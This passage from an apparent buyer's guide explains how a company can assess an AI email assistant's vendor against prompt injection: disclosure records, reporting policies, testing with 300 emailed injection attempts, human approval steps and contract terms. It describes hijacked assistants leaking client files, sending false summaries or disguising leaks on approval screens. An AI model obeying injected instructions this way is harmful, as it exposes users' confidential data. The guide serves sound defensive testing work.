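A vendor that lists 14 flaws from the past two years, with the date of each report and repair, has at least shown that people look for flaws, that their reports reach its engineers, and that the engineers act on them. If another vendor lists none, probably either nobody looked or the vendor doesn't publish what people find. Its product might have had no flaws, but UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested.

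The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives similar advice about CVEs, the public records of known software flaws. Its *Secure by Design Pledge* cautions against treating the mere presence of CVEs as a bad sign, because their number may rise for a while when a vendor starts to improve its security. Vendors that sign the pledge agree to issue a CVE at least for serious flaws that customers must patch themselves or that attackers are already exploiting. The email vendor runs its product on its own servers and can repair most flaws without customers doing anything, so it could honor the pledge and still have no CVEs. The company can therefore learn very little from an empty list.

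A long list can also be a bad sign. If the same kind of flaw keeps coming back, the vendor is probably blocking individual attacks without fixing the cause. It is also worrying if customers or criminals found most of the flaws before the vendor's own testers did.

To judge how quickly a vendor fixes weaknesses, the customer should count the days from the first report to a successful retest, and look at the slowest cases as well as the average. Conventional software flaws, like those in ChatGPT Agent, may take much less time to fix than a weakness in a model's behavior, which may require the developer to retrain the model. A vendor with a good record might temporarily block a serious prompt injection within days and repair the weakness more thoroughly some weeks later.

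Reporting policies contain promises about response times but no measurements of them. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 65 percent included a commitment on response times, compared with 31 percent of the others. The commitments ranged from fixed limits such as 90 days to "as soon as possible".

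The study also found that 36 percent of the vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws, and 27 percent had neither a channel nor any public information about security. Someone who discovers a weakness in such a vendor's product may give up, sell the discovery or publish it without warning. A clean public record is also less reassuring when the vendor has no reporting channel. But a missing channel doesn't prove that the product is weak. Some of these vendors may pay for private testing, and Piao and colleagues think many are young companies that put growth first. The company can ask the email vendor where a researcher should report a prompt injection. If nobody there knows, the vendor probably has no process for handling one.

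The policy should also cover the kind of flaw that threatens the buyer. Only 18 percent of the vendors mentioned AI. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, while only 3 of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted jailbreak reports. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That distinction is fair for this purchase, because the buyer is worried about strangers who send hostile emails. An email vendor that refuses reports of prompt injection would be a much worse choice than one that refuses only reports of jailbreaks.

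### Testing the product as configured

CISA describes a good policy as one that authorizes the public to test the product and commits the vendor not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. If the vendor has no such policy, the customer should get written permission before testing.

The company sets up a test mailbox with invented client files and hires a tester for a few days. OWASP advises using the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as in real use, and sending attacks by the route that untrusted material would take. Here that means emailing the attacks to the test mailbox, because pasting them into the chat window would bypass any filters that inspect incoming mail.

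Before the attacks begin, the tester asks the assistant to forward one of the invented files to an outside address to confirm that outgoing mail is switched on. The tester then sends 300 varied attacks and checks the outgoing mail and the mailbox. The tester also gives the assistant ordinary work to check that it is still useful.

With the vendor's help, the tester can also bypass the model and send forbidden commands to the mail software. OWASP recommends such tests because a rule that exists only in the system prompt is unreliable once an injection has taken over the model. If the mail software sends a message on the model's command without approval, the approval step doesn't protect against a hijacked model.

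Suppose none of the 300 attacks succeeds. By the method described earlier, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1 percent for attackers like this tester. At that rate, if the company receives 100 hostile emails in a year, it would expect about one successful attack and a loss of $40,000. The chance of at least one success that year would be 63 percent.

If many of the 300 attacks were rewordings of each other, they might carry only as much information as 100 independent attacks. The limit would then rise to about 3 percent, or three successes a year.

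### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Many companies that assess their vendors still suffer breaches through them. The organizations in ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reported an average of 12 such breaches a year, though ProcessUnity sells software for managing this risk. A customer should therefore plan for a successful attack.

The most useful limit is to require an employee's approval before the assistant sends or deletes anything. The company can measure how well this works by mixing 20 suspicious drafts, such as a client file addressed to a stranger, into the messages employees review over a few weeks. If employees reject all 20, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 14 percent on the share of such drafts they would miss.

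The next table combines the two limits, assuming 100 hostile emails a year and $40,000 per leaked file. The last row uses an invented success rate for a stronger attacker.

| Case | Success rate | Yearly loss without approval | Yearly loss with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 varied attacks, none successful | Up to 1% | Up to $40,000 | Up to $5,600 |
| 300 similar attacks that count as 100 | Up to 3% | Up to $120,000 | Up to $16,800 |
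| A stronger attacker | 20% | $800,000 | Up to $112,000 |

Each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, so the company can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. In the first two rows, approval cuts the highest plausible loss to about a seventh.

The 1 percent limit does not apply to a stronger attacker, such as a criminal who practices on their own subscription. The company's tester might resemble the three weaker attackers that Gemini 4 Argon withstood, and a customer could not tell this from the 300 failures.

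Approval still helps against a stronger attacker because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. But the 14 percent limit applies only to drafts like the 20 in the exercise. A skilled attacker would make the message look routine, perhaps by using an address that differs from a real client's by one letter.

An employee who approves 60 messages a day will also soon click without reading. OWASP recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue leads people to approve things they would normally reject. The company could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for new recipients, attachments and deletions, but a hijacked assistant could then send text without approval to a known contact whose account the attacker controls.

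The mail software should generate the approval screen and show the real recipient and attachment on it. If the assistant writes the screen's text instead, a hijacked assistant can describe a leak as a routine reply.

Approval does not protect against a false summary, because the assistant sends no message. For the forged bank details, the company needs a different rule, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already has before paying into a new account.

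The company can also limit the damage each successful injection does. It can keep the assistant out of folders with client files, cap the number of messages it sends per hour, and keep deleted mail for 30 days. An injection can't make the assistant leak files from folders it can't open. Restricting access also makes the assistant less useful, so the company has to decide which folders the assistant needs.

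### Terms for later changes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise customers not to rely solely on a provider's own audits. They recommend checking that contracts include audit requirements and clear liability terms, that vendors prove they have fixed problems, and that there is a process for reviewing changes such as new model versions. Information Security Buzz reports that CISA also advises customers to write specific security requirements into their contracts.

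For the email assistant, a short list of terms could cover most of this:

1. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, system prompt, filters, tools or permissions. It may make urgent security fixes at once and report them within two days.
2. After a major change, the vendor repeats the agreed tests, runs a new search for weaknesses and sends the results.
3. The customer may attack its own test account at any time without losing access.
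4. The vendor reports any successful attack on any of its customers within 72 hours.
5. The customer can see a log of what the assistant read, sent and deleted. CISA gives six months of logs at no extra charge as an example.
6. The customer can switch off new features, return to the previous version where possible, and leave without a penalty if the vendor doesn't fix a serious flaw in time.
7. The vendor's answers to the seven questions become part of the contract.

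Urgent fixes are exempt because a strict 30-day rule would leave known holes open for a month. The fourth term covers attacks on other customers because the same injection will probably work on everyone who uses the product. The last term gives the company a remedy of its own if an answer turns out to be false.

Developers sometimes replace a model without renaming it, and the vendor can't give notice of changes it doesn't know about. The vendor's contract with the model's developer should therefore specify a dated version or require notice of changes. The company can also rerun its 300 saved attacks after each change, which costs little.

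### When a buyer can't test or negotiate

A company with 40 employees may have too little bargaining power to get all seven terms, and an individual usually has to accept the standard ones. Advance notice and the ability to switch features off are probably worth asking for first, because a vendor can offer them to every customer.

Small buyers can still ask vendors the questions listed for software customers in CISA and the FBI's *Secure by Demand Guide*, and CISA's *Software Acquisition Guide* includes a web tool for recording the answers. CISA's guidance also recommends asking how the manufacturer plans to eliminate whole classes of flaw. For an email assistant, a good answer would describe limits outside the model, such as the approval step, while "We keep improving our filters" would be a weak answer.

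Small buyers can also pool their money. If 20 firms in a trade association each pay for half a day of testing, together they can buy the two weeks of attacks that none of them could afford alone. The result would apply to all of them only if they used the same settings.

An individual has the most control over permissions. Someone who only wants summaries can deny the assistant permission to send or delete mail. They can also connect a separate mailbox that doesn't receive password resets or bank messages, and check the sent folder from time to time. They can test the approval step by asking the assistant to send a harmless note to their own second address. If the note goes out without a request for approval, the protection is missing or switched off. When a product offers no such controls and the mailbox contains other people's secrets, the sensible choice is not to connect it.

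### Questions that outsiders can't answer

An outsider can't tell whether the vendor ran another test with worse results, whether it knows of an attack that still works, or how many customers have lost data. The customer should ask about these in writing, for example, "Do you know of any attack that currently succeeds against this product?" The vendor may refuse to answer, which doesn't prove that it is hiding something. But if the contract includes a signed "no" that turns out to be false, the customer can hold the vendor responsible.

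Nobody, including the vendor, can say whether a criminal already has a secret working attack or how much better next year's attack software will be. More documents from the vendor won't settle these questions, so the company should assume the answers are unfavorable when it decides what the assistant may read and send.
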